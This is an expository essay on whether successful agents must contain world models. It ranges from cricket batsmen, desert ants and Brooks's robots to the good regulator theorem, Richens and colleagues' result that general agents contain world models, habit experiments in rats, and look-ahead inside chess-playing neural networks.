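McLeod himself found evidence of prediction in a different task. He and Michael Land (2000) recorded the eye movements of three cricket batsmen facing a bowling machine. The batsmen watched the ball leave the machine, then moved their eyes to the spot where it would bounce and waited for it there. The ball arrives in less than a second, and the bounce changes its direction abruptly, so following it all the way would leave little time to correct a stroke.

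Joseph McIntyre and his colleagues (2001) tested astronauts on the Space Shuttle, using a launcher that pushed a ball towards their hand from above. On Earth, such a ball speeds up as it falls, but in orbit it moves at a constant speed. The astronauts got ready to catch it too early, as if they expected it to speed up. This looks like a clear case of misrepresentation, because something in the brain stood for a pull that was no longer speeding up the ball. Other researchers have since argued that simpler visual rules could explain the timing. Both experiments tested the timing of a stroke or a grasp, so they don't show that running fielders calculate where a ball will land.

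In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and his colleagues argued that prediction and simple rules are compatible. They modelled a catcher who sees the ball imperfectly, reacts after a delay and wants to reach it with as little effort as possible, then calculated the best way for that catcher to behave. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, the best behaviour matched the main rules that psychologists had proposed, including Chapman's. Planning ahead worked better when the reaction delay took up much of the flight, or when the catcher's view of the ball was poor compared with how predictably it flew. For example, if a ball was going far over the catcher's head, the best plan could be to turn away, run and look for the ball again later.

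This explains why both kinds of evidence exist, but it doesn't show what goes on in a fielder's head. A planner with a full model of the ball's flight and a runner who knows only the tangent rule would behave alike whenever the ball stayed in view. An experimenter has to hide the ball or change its flight to tell them apart, much as Pfungst blocked the horse's view of the questioner.

On some accounts, the runner who uses the tangent rule also has representations. Something in the brain has to register whether the ball's apparent rise is speeding up, and it plays the same part as the governor's arms. Bechtel would presumably call it a representation of the ball's apparent motion. The experiments count against a different representation, the one of the landing point that Dawkins's reasoning would have led us to expect.

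### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to build whole robots on this principle. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot needs only to sense it in the right way and often enough. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build an inner model of the room, planned a path through it and then moved. They were slow and easily confused when something changed. Brooks instead gave his robots several simple behaviours that ran at the same time. His robot Allen steered away from anything its sonar detected, wandered in a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and headed for distant places when it saw them.

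Another of his robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of it found a can and drove the robot up to it, but never sent the arm a message that a can was there. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning. This worked because Herbert normally stopped in front of cans. If it had stopped for some other reason, the arm would have reached out even though no can was there.

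Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994) that such examples prove little about thinking in general, because the robots were always dealing with things in front of them. They described two kinds of task as "representation-hungry". The first involves thinking about things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when someone plans next year's holiday or works out what would have happened if a bridge had been closed. The second depends on a property shared by things that don't look alike. Stolen goods may be bicycles, paintings or jewellery, and nothing in their appearance marks them as stolen. Someone searching for stolen goods has to respond in the same way to very different sights, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some inner state that stands for the shared property.

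Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from Brooks's laboratory, supports the point about absent things. Toto wandered along walls and stored each landmark it met, with links to neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a landmark, Toto could find its way back even if the landmark was out of sight. Its map was built from simple behaviours and no separate program consulted it, so it fitted Brooks's approach to design. But the map matched the layout of the rooms, and Toto used that match to choose its path, much as Shea's rats do.

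An animal can keep track of a target it can't sense with something much simpler than a map. Desert ants wander for many metres in search of food, then run almost straight back to a nest they can't see by keeping track of the directions and distances they have walked. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) let ants walk ten metres from the nest to some food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, while those with shortened legs went less than six. Ants seem to measure distance by something like counting steps, and each group's error was what we would expect if the ants had taken the number of steps that would have brought them home on their original legs. The count guides the ant when nothing around it shows where the nest is, and it can be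 wrong about how far away the nest is.

Tracking is therefore enough when a signal the system can sense now shows which way to correct, and there is time to do so. Holding an engine's speed, running under a ball that stays in view and avoiding walls all meet these conditions. A stand-in seems necessary when that signal has gone, as it has for the homing ant, or comes too late, as it does for a batsman watching a bounce. It also seems necessary when the signal doesn't exist yet, as when a walker compares routes before setting out. The stand-in can be outside the system, since people write notes and slime moulds leave trails. Some theorists have tried to prove that good enough control always requires a model, but what such a proof would establish depends on whether something as simple as the governor's arms counts as a model.

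## Theorems on whether success requires a model

The best-known attempt at such a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that the brain "must" model its environment. If they were right, step 3 of von Osten's reasoning would follow from steps 1 and 2 whenever the problem is to keep something under control. Their proof shows much less, but it led others to look for conditions under which success does require a model.

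### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns three variables, each with a list of possible states. *S* is the system, which the regulator can't control. *R* is the regulator's response. *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* determine by a fixed rule. Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse where cold, mild and sunny days are equally common. The table gives the outcome of each response on each kind of day.

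| Weather | Heater on | Do nothing | Vents open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Right | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Right | Right |
| Sunny | Too hot | Too hot | Right |

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

*H*(*Z*) = the sum, over all outcomes *z*, of *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*(*z*))

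Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and about 1.58 bits if three outcomes are equally likely. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, so its response is a function of that state, *R* = *h*(*S*). "Simplest" here means only that the regulator doesn't randomise unnecessarily.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin on cold days to decide between the heater and doing nothing, and makes a good choice on other days. The greenhouse is at the right temperature five times in six and too cold once in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the gardener always uses the heater on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. The same change works in general, because entropy falls whenever a likely outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a less likely one. An optimal regulator therefore never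 lets the same state lead to two different outcomes.

The regulator may still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome. On mild days, the gardener could toss a coin between doing nothing and opening the vents, and the greenhouse would be right either way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Replacing each coin toss with a fixed choice leaves a function from weather to response, which completes the proof. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a three-state example with the same entropies.

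### Why the title claims too much

A function can give the same output for many different inputs, or for all of them. The gardener can open the vents on both mild and sunny days, which is optimal even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the gardener then buys a furnace that makes the greenhouse too hot in any weather, and runs it every day. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero. The response never varies either, and a constant response still counts as a function of the weather. The furnace is therefore one of the simplest optimal regulators, although it carries no information about the weather and kills the plants. *A Straightforward Explanation* raises both problems, and credits Daniel Scholten with the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F.

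The proof also assumes that the regulator knows *S* perfectly. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator that merely copied *S* would count as a model of it. If the gardener can see the weather, we would expect the best response to depend only on the weather. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy result to regulators with imperfect knowledge, but that doesn't help with the furnace. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

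Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as needlessly complicated. They also called regulation that responds only to errors, as Watt's governor does, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Such a regulator can't act until something has gone wrong. A cow does better, because it starts to produce heat when its skin senses cold air, before its blood cools.

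Control engineers have a more rigorous result called the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. Watt's governor, for example, reduces the speed error caused by a heavier load but doesn't remove it. The heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. This requires the governor's arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. An extra part could remove the error by opening the valve further while the engine was slow and holding its position once the speed was right. This part would copy the load in a very simple way, since both stay constant once the engine has settled. The classic proof covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to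 causes and add up, and Ruffini says that no complete equivalent exists for other systems.

Ruffini tries to avoid such restrictions by treating regulation as compression. With a good regulator, the shortest program that would print a record of what the world does is Δ bits shorter than it would be without the regulator. Ruffini shows that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2<sup>*M*</sup>/2<sup>Δ</sup>, where *M* is the number of bits of information the two share. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator is very unlikely to share little information with its world.

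This conclusion seems too strong. A regulator that only holds down a noisy machine's off switch makes the record extremely simple, yet it shares almost no information with the machine. A sharper version of the bound in the same paper also divides by 2<sup>*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length of the regulator's own program. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so *K* is at least about as large as *M* and cancels the effect of *M*. The sharper bound therefore doesn't favour regulators that contain a lot of information about the world.

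### Storing information before knowing what it is for

Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the regulator's task. The regulator first receives some information, *X*, and keeps a summary of it, *M*. Further information, *Y*, then determines which decision it faces, and it has to respond using only *M* and *Y*. Wentworth proves that *M* must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given *X*, under four conditions:

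1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
4. The possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best choice in at least one of them.

For example, suppose the gardener studies the sky and the instruments in the morning, then leaves a note for the night watchman. A frost would destroy plants worth £100. Heating the greenhouse all night would save them, but nobody knows the price of fuel until the evening. The watchman should turn on the heating if the chance of frost times £100 is more than the cost of the fuel.

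If fuel always costs £30, the note can be a single word, depending on whether the chance of frost is above 30%. If the price could be anything from £0 to £100, one word isn't enough. When fuel costs £45, a 40% chance of frost and a 50% chance call for different decisions, so the note has to distinguish between them. The same is true of any two different chances, because some price always falls between them. But two mornings with the same chance of frost call for the same decision at every price, even if their skies differ. The shortest note that always works therefore gives only the chance of frost and leaves out the sky.

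The note is a much better example of a model than a furnace that never turns off, because the watchman uses it in place of the weather and it can be wrong. However, the theorem's conditions are strict. If storage were unlimited, the gardener could copy out every instrument reading and leave the watchman to interpret them. The theorem also assumes perfect decisions, so it doesn't cover a watchman who is merely good at the job. And the note describes only the weather, so the watchman has to know separately what the heating does.

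*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator with one thing to maximise needs to model only how well its options score, and that a model of the environment "does not seem so important". The fixed price of £30 illustrates this objection. Wentworth's result depends on the regulator not knowing what it will have to decide.

### Beliefs that depend on the observer

Researchers have built many robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers these too, by redefining what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, its environment and a set of acceptable combinations of their states. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a safe set, which the agent and environment never leave once they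 are in it.

A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree a minute when the heater is on and falls by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees or above and on at 19 or below. If 19 to 21 degrees is acceptable, the safe set has four combinations, which repeat in a cycle:

| Minute | Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | 19 |
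| 1 | On | 20 |
| 2 | Off | 21 |
| 3 | Off | 20 |

In this cycle, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing, when the heater is on, that the temperature is 19 or 20, and when the heater is off, that it is 20 or 21.

These beliefs also change in a reasonable way. Someone who thought the temperature was 19 or 20 and turned on the heater would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then showed 21, they would know it was 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which corresponds to the vaguer belief that it is 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details like this, but not to rule out anything that its evidence leaves open.

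They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, and that every system that fits such an interpretation is a good regulator. The proof is short because the agent's belief in each of its states is the set of environment states that occur with that state in the safe set. For example, the thermostat's belief when the heater is on is the set of temperatures that occur with the heater on.

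The beliefs also depend on what the observer wants. Someone who cared only about the water in the pipes might accept anything from 0 to 100 degrees. In the largest safe set for this goal, the heater can be on at any temperature from 0 to 99, so the thermostat's belief becomes extremely vague, although nothing in the thermostat has changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

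Virgo and colleagues also accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one unchanging belief, that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the safe set. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, where the interpretation should reflect what the detective really knows. They leave open how to measure the difference between the two cases. Because the theorem covers the doorstop as well as the detective, it can't show that success is evidence of a representation inside the system.

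### Agents with many goals

The gardener's note had to contain more when the watchman might face more decisions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps, without assuming that the agents are optimal or that they store as little as possible.

The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, and a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

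The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that picks an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent has to reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

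The failure rate, *δ*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 60% and *δ* is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

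√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Suppose that *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and *δ* is 0. The error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (*δ* = 0.9) gives the same accuracy if it can handle goals of depth 501.

The bound is less informative about rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and the agent is again perfect up to depth 51, the error can be about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without knowing that a rare event is possible.

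### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot also has a red button and a blue one. An experimenter gives it the goal of either pressing red and then getting at most *k* openings in ten pushes, or pressing blue and then getting more than *k*. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

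| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings (red) | Chance of more than *k* (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and sees the robot switch from blue to red at 7. A perfect robot would switch there only if the door opened between about 65% and 74% of the time. Following the procedure from Richens and colleagues, the experimenter subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. The robot never states a probability, so the experimenter infers it from the robot's choices.

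Even a robot with a failure rate of one third would have to switch at 7, because pressing the wrong button at 6 or 7 would leave it with less than two thirds of the best possible chance. More pushes make the estimate more accurate but also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

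Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete set of estimates. The proof uses only a small number of these goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal someone could describe.

### Goals that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if it has only immediate goals, which it must achieve with its first action. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. If a red button opens a door more often than a blue one, the best policy is to press the red button, whether it works 90% of the time or 9%.

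Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer the probabilities from a policy.

Many simpler problem-solving systems also fall outside the main theorem. Watt's governor has only one goal, a steady speed. A fielder who uses the tangent rule only has to reach the ball, so the theorem doesn't imply that the fielder needs a model of its flight. The theorem would apply to a fielder who could also handle requests such as "either let at most three of the next ten balls bounce twice, or let more than three do so".

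### A test with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using simpler goals than those in the proof. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth used in the test | Agents with 500 steps of experience | Agents with 10,000 steps |
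|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because the remaining errors came from gaps in what the agents had learned about the environment.

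However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the test shows that it can recover a model from behaviour. Only the proof supports the claim that agents built without a model acquire one.

### Random choices

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. Randomness can sometimes replace knowledge. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that a fast test for whether a number is prime needs only familiar facts about arithmetic if it uses random numbers, but deeper mathematics if it doesn't. An agent might similarly use random choices to avoid learning about its environment.

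Cifuentes proves that a robot can't succeed without a model if its failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because a robot that chose between a red and a blue button by tossing a coin would press the better one half the time. That would give it at least half the best possible chance of success on every goal involving the door the buttons control, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door. To do better than that, it must favour the right button whenever one is much better than the other.

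The guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that never choose at random. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the largest possible error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open.

A further extension reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle. The goal "at most seven openings in ten pushes" joins 968 different sequences of openings and failures with "or", but Cifuentes shows that goals joining only two sequences are enough.

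### Changes to the environment

Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024 about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. An agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, a model that represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling many goals in a fixed environment.

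Suppose a light and a fan in an office always come on together. Either the light's circuit powers the fan, or the fan's circuit powers the light. An agent that wants them on needs to know only which button turns them on, and an agent with many goals may also need to know how often that button works. Neither agent needs to know which circuit powers the other. But if an electrician disconnects the light, an agent that wants the fan on needs to know whether the fan will still run, which depends on which circuit powers the other.

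This example also shows a limit of the theorem about many goals. The theorem guarantees a model that can predict the results of the agent's own actions in the environment as it is. That model may not help once someone rewires the office, even if the agent has handled every goal perfectly until then.

### Information in a policy

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to use the world itself as their model. They conclude that no training method can produce an agent that handles many long tasks without also giving it a world model. Brooks's robots don't contradict this, because they had only a few goals. The theorem also doesn't refute his view of how robots should work internally, because it doesn't require the agent to consult a separate model.

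Richens and colleagues say that the theorem establishes only that the policy contains a model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment. Whether this counts as having a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026) reports in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still loosely defined, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

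Suppose the robot has no idea how often the door opens, but carries a card with the instruction to press blue if *k* is 6 or less and red if it is 7 or more. It then makes the right choice every time. The experimenter can work out from its choices that the door opens about 65% of the time, but only the experimenter does that calculation. The experimenter's procedure is the same for every agent, so the information about this particular door must come from the robot, but it may be in a form that the robot can't use for anything else.

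The 7 on the card may still be a representation by Shea's test, because the number depends on how sticky the door is, explains the robot's success, and will be wrong if someone oils the hinges. But if the robot had to determine whether the door is more likely to open three times in a row or to stay shut on the first push, it would need another card. A robot that had stored 0.7 could answer by comparing 0.7<sup>3</sup> (0.343) with 0.3.

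An agent that handled a very wide range of goals could hardly store separate instructions for each. As Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth *n*, roughly like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. A capable agent therefore likely stores something more compact and reuses it, as Wentworth's gardener had to. This argument depends on limited memory, which is not a condition of the theorem of Richens and colleagues. It also establishes only what is likely, so finding out whether a particular agent works this way still requires looking inside it.

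The theorem supports the idea that a wide range of successes can be evidence of a model, but only if the goals depend on the environment in different ways, so that no single trick handles them all. The choices also have to come from the agent. If a person who knew the door nodded at the right button each time, the experimenter would get the same estimate of 0.65 from a robot that knew nothing about doors. Richens and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's choices depend only on its goal and what has happened so far, which was not true of von Osten's horse.

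## Deliberation: comparing outcomes before acting

An agent deliberates when it compares what its options would lead to before acting. It can contain a model of its environment without using it to do this. Habit, instinct or a fixed rule can often produce the same good choice as deliberation, though people tend to assume that a good choice came from deliberation.

### Where the testing happens

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) sorts creatures into four kinds by how they find good behaviour, and names them after Charles Darwin, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. All four kinds of creature produce candidates and test them, but the tests happen in different places.

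| Creature | How it finds good behaviour | What a bad idea costs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherits fixed behaviour that natural selection has filtered | The animal dies or leaves fewer offspring |
| Skinnerian | Tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards | The animal suffers the consequences, which may kill it |
| Popperian | Tests actions in its head first | Usually nothing |
| Gregorian | Also uses tools and words that others have made | Often nothing, because others have already paid |

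Popper said that testing ideas in the head "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett adds that this works only if the head contains a lot of information about the world. That information needn't be a miniature copy of the world, since a person can predict that a hot stove will burn them without anything in their head being hot.

Deliberation begins with Popperian creatures, but it isn't clear which animals those are. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, notes that Dennett sometimes includes fish, because they use information about their surroundings to filter out some actions before trying them. Godfrey-Smith objects that this standard would include any animal that can learn to expect food when a bell rings. He argues that the filter has to assess consequences. People can do this, and he thinks some mammals and birds might.

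An animal could learn that wind brings down fruit without realising that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and his colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar puzzle, using a box of food. Two-year-old children found the shortcut, but the crows repeated whatever had brought them food before.

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, draws a related distinction between search in the territory and search in a map. The farmhand who walked to the village a different way each day was searching the territory, while the walker who added up route lengths on her mental map was searching the map. Both could use the same procedure, trying one route after another and keeping the shortest so far.

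A map can save a lot of walking. Suppose the way down has five forks in a row, each with two branches that meet again. Trying all 32 routes would take the farmhand 32 trips, but he can measure all ten branches in two trips and then compare the routes on paper. He can also make the map before he knows where he'll need to go, and use it later for other errands. But a wrong measurement can send him the wrong way, whereas trying every route would show him which is shortest. Natural selection is a selection process like the search on paper, but it tries options only in the world, not on a map.

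### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the view, held by some philosophers, that an act is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about what to do. People can do this thinking well or badly. If every intelligent act required intelligent thinking beforehand, that thinking would require earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

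A chess player may think through three promising moves before choosing one. She first has to pick those three from about thirty legal moves, and picking them well is part of her skill. If she deliberated about which moves to consider, she would first have to decide how to do that. At some point she must simply notice that a move looks promising.

Ryle's argument shows that some intelligent acts don't come from prior deliberation. It leaves open whether others do, and whether deliberation makes a difference when it happens. It also allows for knowledge to guide an act without any separate thinking. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended a version of the view that Ryle attacked, made this point in 2001. For example, someone who opens a door may rely on knowing that the knob turns, without stopping to think about it. The regress isn't a problem for a chess program, because a fixed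 rule can determine which line it examines next, and following that rule takes no intelligence.

### When an outcome loses its value

Psychologists and computer scientists call a choice model-free if it relies on a record of how well each action has turned out, and model-based if it relies on predicting what each action would lead to. A farmhand who remembers only that the mill lane has worked best will take it every morning, and so will a walker who adds up the distances on her map. If both hear that the bridge on the mill lane has fallen, the walker can work out another route immediately. The farmhand's record still ranks the mill lane first, and it will change only after he has walked to the river and had to turn back.

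Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) looked for this difference in rats. The rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then used injections to make the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused it. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. They pressed less if they had come to dislike the food they used to earn than if they had come to dislike the free food.

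The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad. If they had relied only on past rewards, they would have kept pressing.

In 1982, Adams found that long training removed this effect. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back when the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Pressing had apparently become a habit for the rats with more training. Dickinson, Adams and a colleague later found that habits also form more easily when rewards depend on elapsed time rather than on the number of presses.

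Even the rats that cut back may not have been comparing outcomes. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) suggests that simple Popperian creatures rank their options by how each one makes them feel. If so, the lever might remind a rat of the pellets, and the thought of the pellets might bring back the nausea. This takes more than a record of past rewards, because the rat has to link the action to its outcome. But the link is only one step long, and the rat doesn't have to consider any other action.

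It is difficult to train people into habits in the laboratory. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to a loss in an outcome's value, and failed each time. Robert Hardwick and his colleagues (2019) had more success when they limited the time people had to respond. Participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, and then the correct keys for some symbols changed. After four days of practice, people who had to answer within a fraction of a second often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the new one. So practice had formed a habit, but people usually had time to override it.

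### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the two kinds of choice repeatedly lead to different actions. In a simplified version, a player chooses between A and B. A leads to a green room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each room sometimes contains a reward.

Suppose the player chooses A, which rarely leads to the blue room, but she ends up there and wins. A model-free player records that A worked and chooses it again. A model-based player reasons that the blue room is worth returning to and that B leads there more often, so she switches to B.

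The table shows all four possibilities. Every value starts at 0.5. A win moves the relevant value halfway to 1, and a loss moves it halfway to 0. The model-free player updates the value of A itself. The model-based player updates the value of the room, then weights the values of the two rooms by the chance of reaching each.

| Result of choosing A | Model-free values | Next choice | Model-based values | Next choice |
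|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green room, win | A 0.75, B 0.50 | A | A 0.675, B 0.575 | A |
| Blue room, win | A 0.75, B 0.50 | A | A 0.575, B 0.675 | B |
| Green room, no win | A 0.25, B 0.50 | B | A 0.325, B 0.425 | B |
| Blue room, no win | A 0.25, B 0.50 | B | A 0.425, B 0.325 | A |

The players differ only after the rare transitions. In the second row, for example, the model-based value of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.675.

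In the real task, each second stage offered another choice, and the chances of winning drifted, so people had to keep learning. The 17 participants behaved like a mixture of the two players. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning, as the model-free account predicts, but this depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based account predicts.

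Researchers have questioned both parts of this interpretation. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) found that people who received clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like the model-based player, so some of the apparent habit may have been confusion about the task. Thomas Akam and his colleagues (2015) showed that fairly simple strategies can imitate model-based choice. For instance, a player could make every choice in the last column without predicting anything, by following the rule "choose A after a win in the green room or a loss in the blue room, and otherwise choose B". If A and B swapped destinations, a player following this rule would choose wrongly, while one who predicted outcomes could adjust after learning of the swap.

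### Chess without a search program

A conventional chess program deliberates because its programmers wrote a search into it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without one.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates of Stockfish, a very strong chess program that does search. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. To choose a move, the transformer scores each legal move in the current position and picks the one with the highest score.

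The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. In fast online games it reached a rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

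The network can't have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. It compares possible moves, but the program has no built-in procedure for working out what they would lead to. Stockfish did that during training. The network might simply recognise features that tend to go with winning, or it might have learned to look ahead in its own calculations. Its moves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so researchers have had to look inside networks of this kind.

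### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess program. The network normally guides a separate search, but they examined it without that search. It processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for where information about future moves might be.

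In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice of move even before the knight has moved. To test this, they replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. Across 22,500 puzzles, doing this to the square White's second move would go to, like h4 here, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive of the other squares, leaving out two that mattered for obvious reasons, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

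Jenner and colleagues also trained a small program to predict from the network's numbers where that later move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it used an untrained copy of the network. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions. But they chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, and they followed only the best line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, as deliberation requires.

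Later work has found some signs of comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. The paper also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the results varied greatly with the type of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the calculations supporting rival moves in a newer Leela network run largely in parallel.

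These calculations aren't a systematic search. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White could give checkmate immediately, and a search program that looked just one move ahead would have played it. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to an overemphasis on defence.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such mistakes are common. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the last. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present, so the network seemed to have found the solution and then discarded it, usually for a quieter, safer move.

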